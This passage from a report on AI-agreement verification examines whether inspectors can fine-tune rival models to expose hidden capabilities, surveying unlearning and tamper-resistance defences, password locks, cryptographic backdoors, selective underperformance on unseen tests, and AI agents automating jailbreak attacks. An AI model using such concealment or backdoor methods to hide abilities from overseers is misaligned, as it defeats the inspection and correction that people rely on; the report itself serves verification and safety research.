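With α set to 8, the filtered model reached 60% on its training questions after 125 steps, as quickly as the unfiltered model. Without rescaling, it took 150 steps. The researchers could also make the unfiltered model look filtered by setting α to 1/24. It then needed 225 steps to reach 60%, although it still had all its original knowledge.

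Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once an attacker allows for this effect. Their results are less clear on questions the models had not trained on. The rescaled filtered model scored 54% on these, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model, but three runs of each are too few to tell whether the gap is real. Even so, inspectors could easily add rescaling to their attacks, because it takes a single pass through the weights and needs no data.

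Filtering can also be combined with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from their training data, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. They then used some of the removed documents to push the model the other way. In simplified form, an ordinary training step changes the weights θ to

θ − η∇L(θ),

where L is the model's error in predicting the text it is meant to learn, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is the learning rate. After every 50 such steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step of

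θ + cη∇M(θ),

where M is the error on medical text and c sets the strength. The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model level with an unfiltered one.

| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
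| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, DETER multiplied the attacker's work by about 20 and did little harm to general ability. This is the best recent evidence for the third view, since resistance to attack grew with model size while unlearning stayed barely better than filtering alone.

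However, larger models also take more compute to train. Glarou and Jaggi used about 20 tokens of training data per weight, so the largest model was trained on roughly 20 billion tokens. The attack needed about 0.01% as many tokens as training did for the largest model, and 0.02% for the smallest, so it did not grow relative to training. An inspector with 1% of the training compute could do about a hundred times as much fine-tuning as the largest model required. Glarou and Jaggi also measured success mainly by how well the models predicted medical text, which is very different from a dangerous skill.

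### Rehearsing a longer attack

A developer who wants to stop a finished model from complying with harmful requests can simulate attacks on it, as TAR does. TAR takes a lot of computation because it simulates a new attack for each update to the defence. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which makes longer simulated attacks practical by using each one many times.

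In the standard version, PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps. It then subtracts the original weights from the attacked ones to get the attack vector, δ, which records how far the attack moved each weight. For the next 1,000 steps, it trains the original model to minimise

½L(θ + δ) + ½L(θ),

where L is the error in giving safe responses to harmful requests. The first term trains the model to stay safe after the attack has moved its weights, and the second keeps it safe before any attack. PATCHER then simulates a new attack on the improved model and repeats the cycle, 15 times in all. The whole process took 2.25 hours in the main experiment, slightly less than TAR.

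The researchers attacked a model with 1.5 billion weights by fine-tuning every weight for 2,000 steps on harmful examples from three datasets, mixed with school mathematics. They then measured how many requests the model fulfilled from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Defence | After an attack with BeaverTails | After an attack with PKU-SafeRLHF | After an attack with Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
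| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER did best when the attacker used BeaverTails, the dataset that had supplied its rehearsal examples. Against Toxic-DPO, it was only a few points better than ordinary safety training. After the Toxic-DPO attack, the model still fulfilled 57.3% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, another dataset. PATCHER also became less effective as the attacker used more examples. An inspector could therefore use more examples and avoid data that the state seemed likely to have rehearsed against.

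The paper's own theory gives a reason to expect trouble from longer attacks. The developer wants to improve the model's safety after an attack of T_test steps but rehearses only T_train steps, so the direction in which it adjusts the weights is partly wrong. For small learning rates, the relative error is at most about

η[M₁T_test + M₂G(T_test − T_train)].

Here M₁ and M₂ are upper limits on how sharply the harmful and safe training errors can curve, and G is an upper limit on the size of the attacker's updates relative to the defender's. A longer rehearsal shrinks the second term, but the first grows with the length of the real attack however long the developer rehearses. The theory therefore offers less assurance the longer an inspector trains, though it doesn't prove that long attacks will succeed, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the error.

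PATCHER's tests measure whether a model complies with requests, not what it knows. If a model kept refusing under a fine-tuning attack, an inspector could not reliably measure its skill.

### Models that destroy themselves

Some developers try to make a successful attack worthless. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a defence designed to make a model lose general ability as someone trains it to be harmful.

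The method uses gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase an error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let a be the gradient of the model's error on harmful examples and b the gradient of its error on harmless ones. An attacker's training step moves the weights by −ηa, which changes the harmless error by approximately

−η(a · b) = −η|a||b|cos φ,

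where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, cos φ is positive and the attacker's step also improves the model at harmless tasks. SEAM trains the model to make cos φ negative, so the same step makes it worse at them. It also raises the model's initial error on harmful answers. The attacker then has to take more steps, and each one does more damage.

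Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The model stayed safe under weak attacks, but the strongest attack in their main comparison cut its average score on four general tests from about 51% to below 30%, close to guessing on some of them. Harmless fine-tuning still worked, and after training on school mathematics, for example, the defended model scored 17.3%, compared with 18.8% for the undefended one.

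An obvious countermeasure is to mix harmless examples into the training data so that the model keeps its general skills. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6%, but SEAM's rose only to 9.5%. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attack could bring out one harmful task while preserving general ability, which is close to what an inspector would attempt. Abliteration, which involves no training on harmful answers, has already removed most of SEAM's refusals.

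Other models trained to self-destruct under harmful fine-tuning have not always done so. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulate one step of harmful fine-tuning and train the resulting model to repeat a fixed error message in ordinary conversation. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked a version of Zephyr-7B protected in this way, its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 at the highest learning rate. Its general accuracy fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, so it kept most of its ability.

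When Rosati and colleagues compare defences, they count a collapsed model as a success for the defence, but an inspector would count it as a failed measurement.

### Which defences would mislead an inspector

A defence that keeps a misuser from getting a dangerous ability may still let an inspector learn the truth. If the model never acquired the ability, fine-tuning won't find it, and the inspector's low score is correct for that model. The score is wrong if the model still has the ability and the owner has a way to use it that the inspector lacks. Verification therefore depends on how much easier it is for the owner to recover the ability than for the inspector.

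| Method | State of the ability | The owner's way back | What a low score is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, with or without DETER | Mostly never learned | Supplying the missing material | Probably correct, if inspectors supplied it too |
| Ordinary unlearning | Largely still there | A short round of fine-tuning | Wrong at first, but inspectors can correct it |
| PATCHER | Probably still there, behind refusals | Fine-tuning it was not trained to resist | Little, if the model still refuses |
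| SEAM | Probably still there, behind refusals | A method that avoids the trap | Little, if the model refuses or has collapsed |
| A secret trigger that survives fine-tuning | Still there | Typing the trigger | Wrong, and inspectors cannot tell |

Even a filtered model's low score shows only what the model can do without the missing material, which its owner could supply in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested their models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well with the passage. An identity check based on the weights would not detect added documents, so inspectors would have to give the model the relevant documents during the test. Adding circuit-breaking stopped the filtered models from using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and documents together, so an inspector allowed to use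 both would be in a strong position.

Filtering may also suit some abilities better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents, and they cite other research in which filtering did not reliably prevent toxic behaviour. An attack on a power grid draws on ordinary programming and engineering as well as specialised facts. A state could filter out manuals for substation equipment but hardly everything about programming. The resulting model might quickly learn the missing facts, and inspectors would then be right to worry about it.

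### Why slow relearning is weak evidence

An inspector could try to tell a missing ability from a hidden one by how fast the model learns it in training. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that if a model resists many kinds of tampering, that would be strong evidence that it lacks the ability. The Wikipedia experiment supports this, since harmless training revived the hidden knowledge but left the filtered models unchanged. However, rescaling made an unfiltered model relearn more slowly than a filtered one, so a state could use rescaling to make a model appear to lack an ability it has.

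Rosati, Carbo and colleagues give a simple example of how knowledge can remain when relearning is slow. Their model has a single weight, which starts at zero, and it learns a secret whose value is either +1 or −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step moves the weight to +0.1 or −0.1. The model then trains on harmless examples whose correct answer is zero, and each one shrinks the weight by a tenth. After 50 of them, the weight is about ±0.0005, so the model's answer is practically zero. Fine-tuning would take almost as long to teach the secret to this model as to one that had never learned it. But the sign of the weight still shows which value the secret had, and an owner who knew this could recover it by multiplying the weight by 2,000. Large models are far more complicated, and nobody has shown that a state could hide a useful skill this way.

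The same paper also shows that knowledge can appear to be completely gone and return at once. Suppose a model produces its output from

Z(x) = Wφ(x) + b,

where φ(x) is a set of features that the model has learned to recognise in question x, and W and b are weights. If the owner sets W to zero, the output is the same for every question, so nobody could extract an answer from it. The features are still there, though, and the effect of a small change to W depends on them and not on W's current value. In one case, a single training step restored the lost behaviour. This would be easy for an inspector to catch, but it shows why a state could not prove compliance just by showing that a model's outputs contain no dangerous information.

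The choice of attack can also mislead inspectors. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that some unlearned models seemed robust when the attacker trained them only on permitted material, but returned most of the forgotten content once the attacker also had the forgotten material. With one common training method, no model recovered any forgotten content, and with another, every model lost its general ability. Neither result is evidence about the defences. Inspectors who practised on planted abilities would learn that such an attack was useless.

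A score can also rise after an attack for an innocent reason. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the models whose unlearning looked best before an attack generally regained the most forgotten knowledge after it, which suggests that the unlearning methods had hidden knowledge more than removed it. But the attack also partly repaired one badly damaged model as a whole, raising its general accuracy from 26% to 55% and its score on the forgotten subject by 17 percentage points. Inspectors should therefore measure general ability alongside the forbidden skill before they accuse a state of hiding anything.

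The training data would be better evidence of filtering than the speed of relearning. A state could let inspectors search the data and re-run parts of the declared training, which would show whether the model had ever been trained on the forbidden material.

### Which kinds of progress help and which do harm

Better removal methods would help states comply. A state that wanted a strong general model could leave out the forbidden knowledge and submit a model that really was within the limit. It would also face less risk of a false alarm, because a model that learns a subject slowly is harder to push over the limit by accident. Fewer false alarms would lower the recovery rate needed to deter cheating, from 24% to as little as 20% in the earlier example. Inspectors could also train models for longer, which would improve their chance of finding abilities that another state had hidden.

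Better concealment would make inspections less informative. Suppose a new way of locking a model's capabilities cut the rate at which fine-tuning recovers them to 10%, and the inspecting state began by thinking there was a 30% chance that its rival was cheating. If the inspection found nothing, that estimate would fall only to about 28%.

PATCHER and SEAM would weaken verification most if a state could combine their resistance to fine-tuning with a private way to restore the ability. Le and colleagues built a circuit-broken model that already works somewhat like this on a small scale, since its password unlocked it far better than fine-tuning did. Developers also have a commercial reason to pursue such designs, because they could offer sensitive abilities only to trusted customers, as with the removable modules that Roland and colleagues describe.

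## Whether the attacker's advantage can last

The first and third views differ mostly about the future. In both, attackers have beaten most defences so far, but the first view depends on this staying true for as long as an agreement is in force. Breaking one more safeguard would not settle the disagreement, because the next one might hold. Theory can rule out some kinds of defence in advance, and the history of older machine-learning defences gives a rough idea of how likely the rest are to hold.

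### A defence that makes training diverge

Fine-tuning only works if each training step is the right size. Rosati and colleagues built a defence, SpecDef, that exploits this, and then worked out how to defeat it.

Suppose a model consists of a single weight, 2, so an input of 1 gives an output of 2. Replacing that weight with 2,000, followed by a second weight of 0.001, leaves the output at 2. But a training step that adds 0.001 to the second weight now raises the output to 4, whereas the same step would have raised the original model's output only to 2.001. An attacker therefore has to take much smaller steps to keep training stable, and steps below a certain size no longer teach the model anything.

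SpecDef does this to some of a model's weight matrices. Any matrix W equals a product UΣVᵀ, in which U and Vᵀ rotate or reflect a vector and Σ stretches it in certain directions. The amounts of stretching are the matrix's singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest of them by a number α, which turns Σ into Σ̃, and then adds a layer C that cancels the change:

C = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ, so C(UΣ̃Vᵀ) = UΣVᵀ = W.

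The model's answers stay the same, apart from rounding errors. Even when α was one billion, scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than about one point. The procedure needs no training, and on ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights it took less than 15 seconds.

In their main tests, Rosati and colleagues took an 8-billion-weight Llama model that had undergone unlearning and changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers. Without SpecDef, ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score on the WMDP biology questions above 60% within an average of 120 steps or fewer, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef and α set to 10,000, every run diverged almost immediately at all five learning rates, meaning the model's ability to predict text collapsed. Its biology score stayed at about 20%.

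Some optimisers, the programs that decide how to adjust the weights, take account of how sharply the error curves, so they might have worked better. Rosati and colleagues tried three. The most successful, Muon, still exceeded 60% at one learning rate when α was 1,000, but every run diverged when α was 100,000. Sophia and AdaHessian failed at lower values of α.

A state could put a password lock on a model and then apply SpecDef. The password would still work, since SpecDef doesn't change the model's answers, but an inspector's usual fine-tuning would fail. The inspector would at least know something was wrong, because SpecDef also blocks harmless training.

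### What it costs to undo

The inspector could multiply C by the matrix next to it to recover the original W. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They did not try to disguise the added layers, because they had found a more general attack that would work even if the owner had hidden the compensation elsewhere in the network.

The attack splits each inflated matrix into several milder ones. If the largest singular value is 1,000,000, the attacker can write

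UΣ̃Vᵀ = (UΣ̃^(1/3)) (Σ̃^(1/3)) (Σ̃^(1/3)Vᵀ),

where Σ̃^(1/3) contains the cube roots of the singular values. The product is the same, so the model still gives the same answers, but no factor has a singular value above 100. One layer has become three.

Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a network with n layers. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can reduce this value to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1)n layers. With M = 1,000,000 and k = 3, it falls to 100 with at most 2n extra layers, or 80 for a 40-layer network. If the defender raised M a thousandfold, to one billion, the attacker could still get it below 100 with k = 5 and at most 4n extra layers. Even a large increase in M therefore adds only modestly to the attacker's work.

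The experiments agree with the theorem. When Rosati and colleagues defended one layer of the Llama model with α at 1,000,000, adding one layer did not help, but adding two let fine-tuning reach 60% in 100 steps, compared with 80 steps for the undefended model. They also defended every layer of a much smaller model with 360 million weights. Undoing the strongest version of this defense, with α at 10 million, made the model about ten times larger and increased the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A tenfold increase in size would be a serious expense for a model with a trillion weights, but Rosati and colleagues do not expect such costs to stop a state.

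The theorem covers feed-forward networks, in which information passes through the layers in order, and extending it to other common designs requires further technical assumptions. It also assumes that the defender slows training by inflating singular values. A companion theorem supports this assumption by showing that nothing else in the network can increase the curvature without limit if the inputs are bounded and the operations between the weight matrices do not amplify signals much.

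Even if an attacker restores the speed of training, it may not reveal an ability. The attacker still needs suitable examples, and if the developer filtered relevant material out of the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, there may be little to reveal. The theorem gives no estimate of how long an attacker would need against PATCHER, which affects how a model behaves after an attack more than how fast it can learn. The theorem also does not cover locks that depend on a secret key. Rosati and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods as one direction for future defences.

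### Locks built from cryptography

A password lock is a type of backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a trigger. Most theoretical work on backdoors concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In the standard example, a company trains a model to approve or reject loans and keeps a secret way to get any application approved.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes one such backdoor, built from digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the message specifies. Otherwise it behaves normally. Even someone who can read the checking procedure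 can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

They also built backdoors that are hard to detect even for someone who has all the weights. These work in networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. The owner draws those weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended this idea to a class of deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their backdoor lets the owner change an input substantially while barely changing the model's output.

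| Backdoor | Guarantee | Main assumption | Does it cover fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Without the key, nobody can efficiently find a trigger, even with the weights | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Yes, for most natural versions |
| One hidden layer with random weights | Nobody can efficiently tell that the model has a backdoor, even with the weights | Certain lattice or graph problems are hard | Left open |
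| Deep network with a random first layer | Even unlimited computing power gives little chance of telling | Hard lattice problems keep others from finding equally strong examples | Only if the first layer stays frozen |

The last result would therefore not cover an inspector who trains every weight. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, put a similar backdoor into modern image classifiers. It survived several defences, including one that removes inactive weights and then fine-tunes the model, but its undetectability is a conjecture. They also describe a 2024 backdoor for language models, by Draguns and colleagues, that builds cryptographic functions into the weights. No efficient attacker can trigger it without the secret, even with full access to the weights, although an inspector might detect it. Eggen and colleagues do not say whether this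 guarantee survives fine-tuning.

The signature check survives because fine-tuning adjusts only weights that affect the model's output on the training examples. None of those examples contains a valid signature, so the check never switches on and its weights receive no updates. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can rebuild any network so that gradient descent has no effect on it. The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original and takes a majority vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same and the gradient is zero. An inspector could defeat this defense by deleting two of the copies and training the third.

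A state could adapt the signature check to hide a skill by putting a weak network and a strong one side by side and letting the check choose between them. Without a signature, the strong network would have no effect on the output, so fine-tuning would neither change that network nor reveal its skill. The usual explanation for why fine-tuning works so well would not apply, since there would be no simple rule for training to weaken.

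But the strong network would still be in the weights. Eggen and colleagues point out that someone who inspects the weights can easily find the signature check. An inspector could then force the switch open without forging a signature. The theorems apply to the trigger and do not show that the skill behind it is inaccessible. An inspector facing this design would have to examine and edit the weights as well as train them.

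To stop an inspector who has the weights from separating the check from the skill, the state would have to scramble the whole computation, which cryptographers call obfuscation. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that an efficient defence against backdoors is impossible for classes of function rich enough to support obfuscation. The proof covers classifiers with randomly chosen triggers, so it does not show that a state could hide a skill from fine-tuning. Bogdanov and colleagues describe existing backdoors based on strong obfuscation as inefficient and far from practical. Obfuscation is still the best theoretical reason to doubt that the inspector's advantage is permanent, because a practical version might protect the skill as well as the trigger.

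A state also could not create a lock of cryptographic strength just by training a model on examples, which is how researchers make password-locked models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that the owner installs by training a model on examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. If this training can teach the model to recognise the triggers, an inspector with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise them by running the same training.

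Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The owner's success and the inspector's rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when it was a random cryptographic key.

The result would not help an inspector find an ordinary password, because it assumes that the inspector already has some inputs that contain the trigger. It is mainly useful for showing that, to make a stronger lock, the owner would have to write the secret directly into the weights or tamper with the randomness used in training. So far, the constructions that do this have proofs only for special cases.

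*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how to remove backdoors without finding them. Its proofs apply when the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, which is unlikely for a skill like hacking. Removing the backdoor from a locked model could also leave only the weak behaviour, when the inspector wants to see the strong behaviour that the trigger would have released.

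### The record of older defences

Researchers have had a similar contest over image classifiers. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture, and for more than a decade researchers have proposed defences that others then broke. One lesson was to use adaptive attacks, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as attacks designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works.

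Defences kept failing even after testing improved. By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defences ran adaptive tests on them, compared with almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks on thirteen defences from leading conferences, which reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what its designers had claimed. The paper covers all the defences originally selected, so none that held were left out. The attacks were usually simpler than those the designers had tried, and used already well-known techniques.

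The same thing happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jailbreaks get a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injections hide an attacker's instructions in text the model reads. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues got above 90% against most of the defences. Two defences that stopped all but about 1% of a fixed set of attacks failed more than 95% of the time against a search that adapted to them.

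The attacks in these two studies broke all 25 defences tested. If the 25 had been drawn independently and at random from the defences a cheating state might use, the formula for planted abilities would give 95% confidence that attackers can break at least 89% of such defences. But they were not a random sample, and some were only partly broken. Even so, this record makes it unwise to believe that a new defence will last just because its designers could not break it.

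An inspector has more freedom than most of these attackers, who could change only the model's input. In other ways, the comparison makes an inspector's job look easier than it is:

- The earlier attackers knew how the defence worked, and an inspector may not.
- They could tell when they had succeeded, and they knew that success was possible. An inspector may be looking for an ability that isn't there.
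- One bad answer often counted as a break. An inspector checking a limit of 50 successful attacks on simulated substations has to recover a skill that works reliably.
- They had no deadline. TAR appeared in August 2024, and Qi and colleagues published their attack on it that December. An inspector with six weeks might have had to report a low score.

The more basic uncertainty is whether future defences will resemble these or modern encryption. Nasr and colleagues distinguish a defence that an attacker can break with a day of computation on a cluster of chips from one that would take more computation than anyone could perform. The defences against fine-tuning described so far all look like the first kind. If a state could build the second kind into a useful model, the long record of broken defences would be weak evidence that an attacker could break it.

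### Automating the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needed its own careful analysis. If that were still true, the supply of expert attackers would limit how thoroughly an inspector could test a model. AI systems have since started to do some of this work.

*Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote new attack algorithms. The attacks search for a short string of text that makes a model give a chosen response. The researchers gave an agent, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the code for more than 30 existing attacks and a program that scored new ones. For about 100 rounds, the agent proposed an attack, ran it and studied the result.

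In one test, the agent developed attacks on an OpenAI model that screens requests for safety. Two separate runs produced attacks that succeeded on 75% and 80% of 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the best existing attack succeeded on 48%. In another test, the agent developed its attacks on three unrelated models. The best attack then worked every time against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best earlier method worked 82% of the time.

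Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning old attacks, and new ideas were rare. The agent did much worse when it started with only one of the earlier methods, even with internet access. AI agents have also been less successful at breaking a wide range of defences from scratch. In AutoAdvExBench, an earlier test that *Claudini* describes, the best agents broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 21% of those from real research.

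These experiments attacked models through their inputs, so they are indirect evidence about fine-tuning. But several of the successful attacks on tamper-resistant models also came from trying different learning rates, schedules and training examples, and an agent could search through those options with little effort. This would help an inspector more against variations on known defences than against a new kind of defence, where the agent would have no similar attacks to build on. The score might also stay flat until an attack suddenly worked, which would give the agent nothing to learn from.

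A state could use the same kind of agent to generate and test thousands of locks, then submit a model protected by the one that held up best. *Claudini* demonstrates the attacking half of this process but leaves open how automation on both sides will change the balance. The inspector would still move second, but the state could spend years on its search and would know exactly what it was trying to hide.

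The attacker's advantage could also depend on which side has the better AI. If an agreement limits general ability, a cheating state may have a stronger model than its inspectors are allowed to own, and it could use that model to design the lock. Under a narrow limit, such as one on attacks against power grids, both sides could legally use equally capable research agents.

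## How inspection rules decide which side has the advantage

The researchers who broke published safeguards had the weights, could try any method and could keep going until something worked. An inspector would have only as much of this freedom as the agreement allowed. Two agreements could set the same limit on attacks against power grids but give inspectors different amounts of freedom, and the recovery rate might be high under one and close to zero under the other.

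| What laboratory attackers had | A rule that would grant it | A rule that would take it away |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Inspectors may copy, edit and train the model inside a secured facility | Inspectors may only ask questions, or send training jobs for the owner's staff to run |
| Free choice of method | Inspectors choose data and settings after the state submits its model | The owner approves every test in advance |
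| No deadline | Inspectors may return when methods improve | Inspectors get one visit of fixed length |

Each state would probably have to accept whatever inspection terms it demanded of its rival. The state with the better models has more secrets to lose, so it may be harder to persuade.

### What the published proposals allow

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification methods, points out that proposed agreements rely largely on controlling the hardware needed to build advanced AI. Three of the main studies of verification also discuss testing a rival's models, but none appears to define a right for inspectors to fine-tune those models.

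*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, acknowledges that effective evaluation may require fine-tuning or access to a model's internals, and suggests that inspectors could do this work in a data centre that both sides trust. The alternative is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Fine-tuning there would be complicated because the states would have to specify which code to approve and what the evaluators could see. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a mutually trusted data centre was one to six years away. They warned that it may be impossible to prove that testers have brought out everything a sufficiently advanced model can do.

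MIRI's 2026 summary of their work focuses on keeping evaluations secure and catching a state that submits a weaker model. It mentions that no defence can yet stop a determined attacker who has the weights from bypassing a model's trained rules of behaviour. MIRI treats this as a weakness of such rules and does not suggest that inspectors could exploit it.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues, lists fine-tuning among the ways to find hidden capabilities. But under its main scheme, both sides read the testing code before it runs, and the inspected state can refuse any test. Harack and colleagues also worry that a password lock might hide an ability so completely that no trace remains for training to strengthen. This worry is justified for reinforcement learning but seems too pessimistic for supervised fine-tuning.

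Baker and colleagues focus on how to run the tests without leaking secrets and leave the content of the tests open. One restriction they mention would let inspectors run a model but not freely read individual weights. Depending on how the states worded it, the restriction could still allow some fine-tuning.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives model owners even more control. It lets a central technical body require evaluations of declared models, but states can access models they did not train only if the owner agrees.

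Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. China and the United States agreed in September to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Neither country gives outside evaluators a continuing role inside its own AI companies. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but independent evaluators have no enforceable right to follow a model's training, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. In the United States, such access is a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how far the two countries could go in checking each other's commitments.

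### Direct access or a training interface

Inspectors could fine-tune a model without holding its weights. They would submit examples and settings through a training interface, the owner's computers would train the model, and the inspectors would question the resulting model.

This would be enough for many of the attacks that recovered hidden abilities, since those needed only good examples and a suitable learning rate. But inspectors could not edit the weights to suppress refusals, undo a rescaling that slows learning, or find and bypass a signature check. They would also depend on the owner to run each job as requested. An owner who secretly lowered the learning rate could make a weak defence look strong, just as TAR looked strong at the lowest rate that Rosati and colleagues tried.

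The inspected state therefore has the advantage if the inspector only gets an interface, but loses it to the inspector under direct access. It has reason to refuse direct access, because someone might steal the weights.

The states could reduce this risk by controlling what leaves the facility. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre in which human assessors report only one bit, yes or no, for each judgement. One bit is enough for checking a capability limit, because an inspector only has to report whether any score exceeded it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 trillion bits, so nobody could smuggle it out in a few yes-or-no answers.

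The assessors would still remember what they had seen. Harack and colleagues consider banning them from working for any state or major AI company for some years. They also consider having the assessors live and work at an isolated site for years, but think this would usually be unworkable. Either restriction would make it harder to recruit the experts who are best at breaking defences.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two countries might instead build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both trust to run experiments and fine-tune the model. Baker and colleagues note that people can erase an AI system's memory afterwards. But a state that helped to build the bot would know how it attacks, and could practise against it until it found a way to lock the model that the bot could not undo. So inspectors would need to be able to give the bot private data and methods.

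### How much training, and for how long

The proposals do not appear to specify how much computing power inspectors may use for fine-tuning, but the experiments suggest how to set a limit. If a state trained its model on 20 trillion tokens and inspectors could use 1% as much computing power, they could train on about 200 billion tokens. That would be enough for roughly 650 attacks of the length O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models, not counting the computing power needed to test the results.

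A large training budget helps the inspector, but an honest state could reasonably object that so much training might teach its model the forbidden skill. With enough attempts, the model could also exceed the limit by luck. Suppose the model's true success rate is 45%, the limit is 50 successes on 100 problems, and the inspectors' training makes no difference. The model has about a 13% chance of scoring above 50 on any one test. If inspectors make 20 training attempts and test the resulting model on 100 new problems each time, the chance that at least one score exceeds the limit is about 94%.

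Inspectors could solve this by retesting the highest-scoring version on 1,000 new problems. A model with a true success rate of 45% would then have less than a one in a thousand chance of solving more than 500. The agreement could let inspectors make many attempts as long as they confirmed the result this way. It could also limit how many examples of the forbidden task they use in each attempt, so that they could search widely for a suitable learning rate or method without teaching the model to attack power grids.

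The rules need to set the length of an inspection separately from its computing budget, because a large budget is of little use to a team that has to leave after a week. The blue team in the auditing game ran out of time before it trained Oak on the right task. But the inspected state might refuse a long inspection if it could not use its model until the inspectors had finished. The states could compromise by letting it use the model after a short first round of tests while a longer investigation continued. A cheating state might then benefit from the model's hidden ability for several months before anyone found it.

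### Who supplies the examples

The best training examples for this inspection would be working attacks on power grids. An inspecting state might not want to bring them into a facility that its rival helps run, because they would reveal which equipment it knows how to break into.

The inspected state would worry that training on those examples could produce a copy of its model that is better than the original at attacking power grids. The tests might also reveal military secrets. Harack and colleagues give the example of an inspector who tests whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learns about a possible weakness in the other side's forces. Tests on simulated substations could similarly reveal how much the inspected state knows about its rival's grid.

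Confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data hidden while a program processes it, could in principle protect both sides' secrets. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that NVIDIA's version worked only on single-chip setups, which would be far too small for fine-tuning the largest models. The agreement could also require every fine-tuned copy to be destroyed.

An agreed public set of examples would avoid some of these disputes but favour a cheating state. The state could make its model show its full ability on substations like those in the set and underperform on all others. Inspectors would need at least some examples that the state had never seen.

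Inspectors would also benefit from access to earlier versions of the model. Harack and colleagues describe tests during training that can examine these versions. If the owner added a lock near the end of training, an earlier version might show the ability without fine-tuning. Inspectors would have to confirm that the versions were genuine, and earlier versions would not help if the owner had built in the lock from the start.

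The same authors suggest running small experiments with the owner's training algorithm on known data to estimate how ability should grow with model size. This would help inspectors interpret a null result, because they could compare the submitted model's score with the expected score. The owner might refuse to hand over the algorithm, which Harack and colleagues say could be the most sensitive information in a declaration.

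### Secret methods and the right to refuse

PATCHER protected its model best against the dataset its developers had used for rehearsal. A state that knew the inspector's data and settings could rehearse against them, so secrecy helps the inspector. But the inspected state has good reason to distrust a secret program running on its most valuable model.

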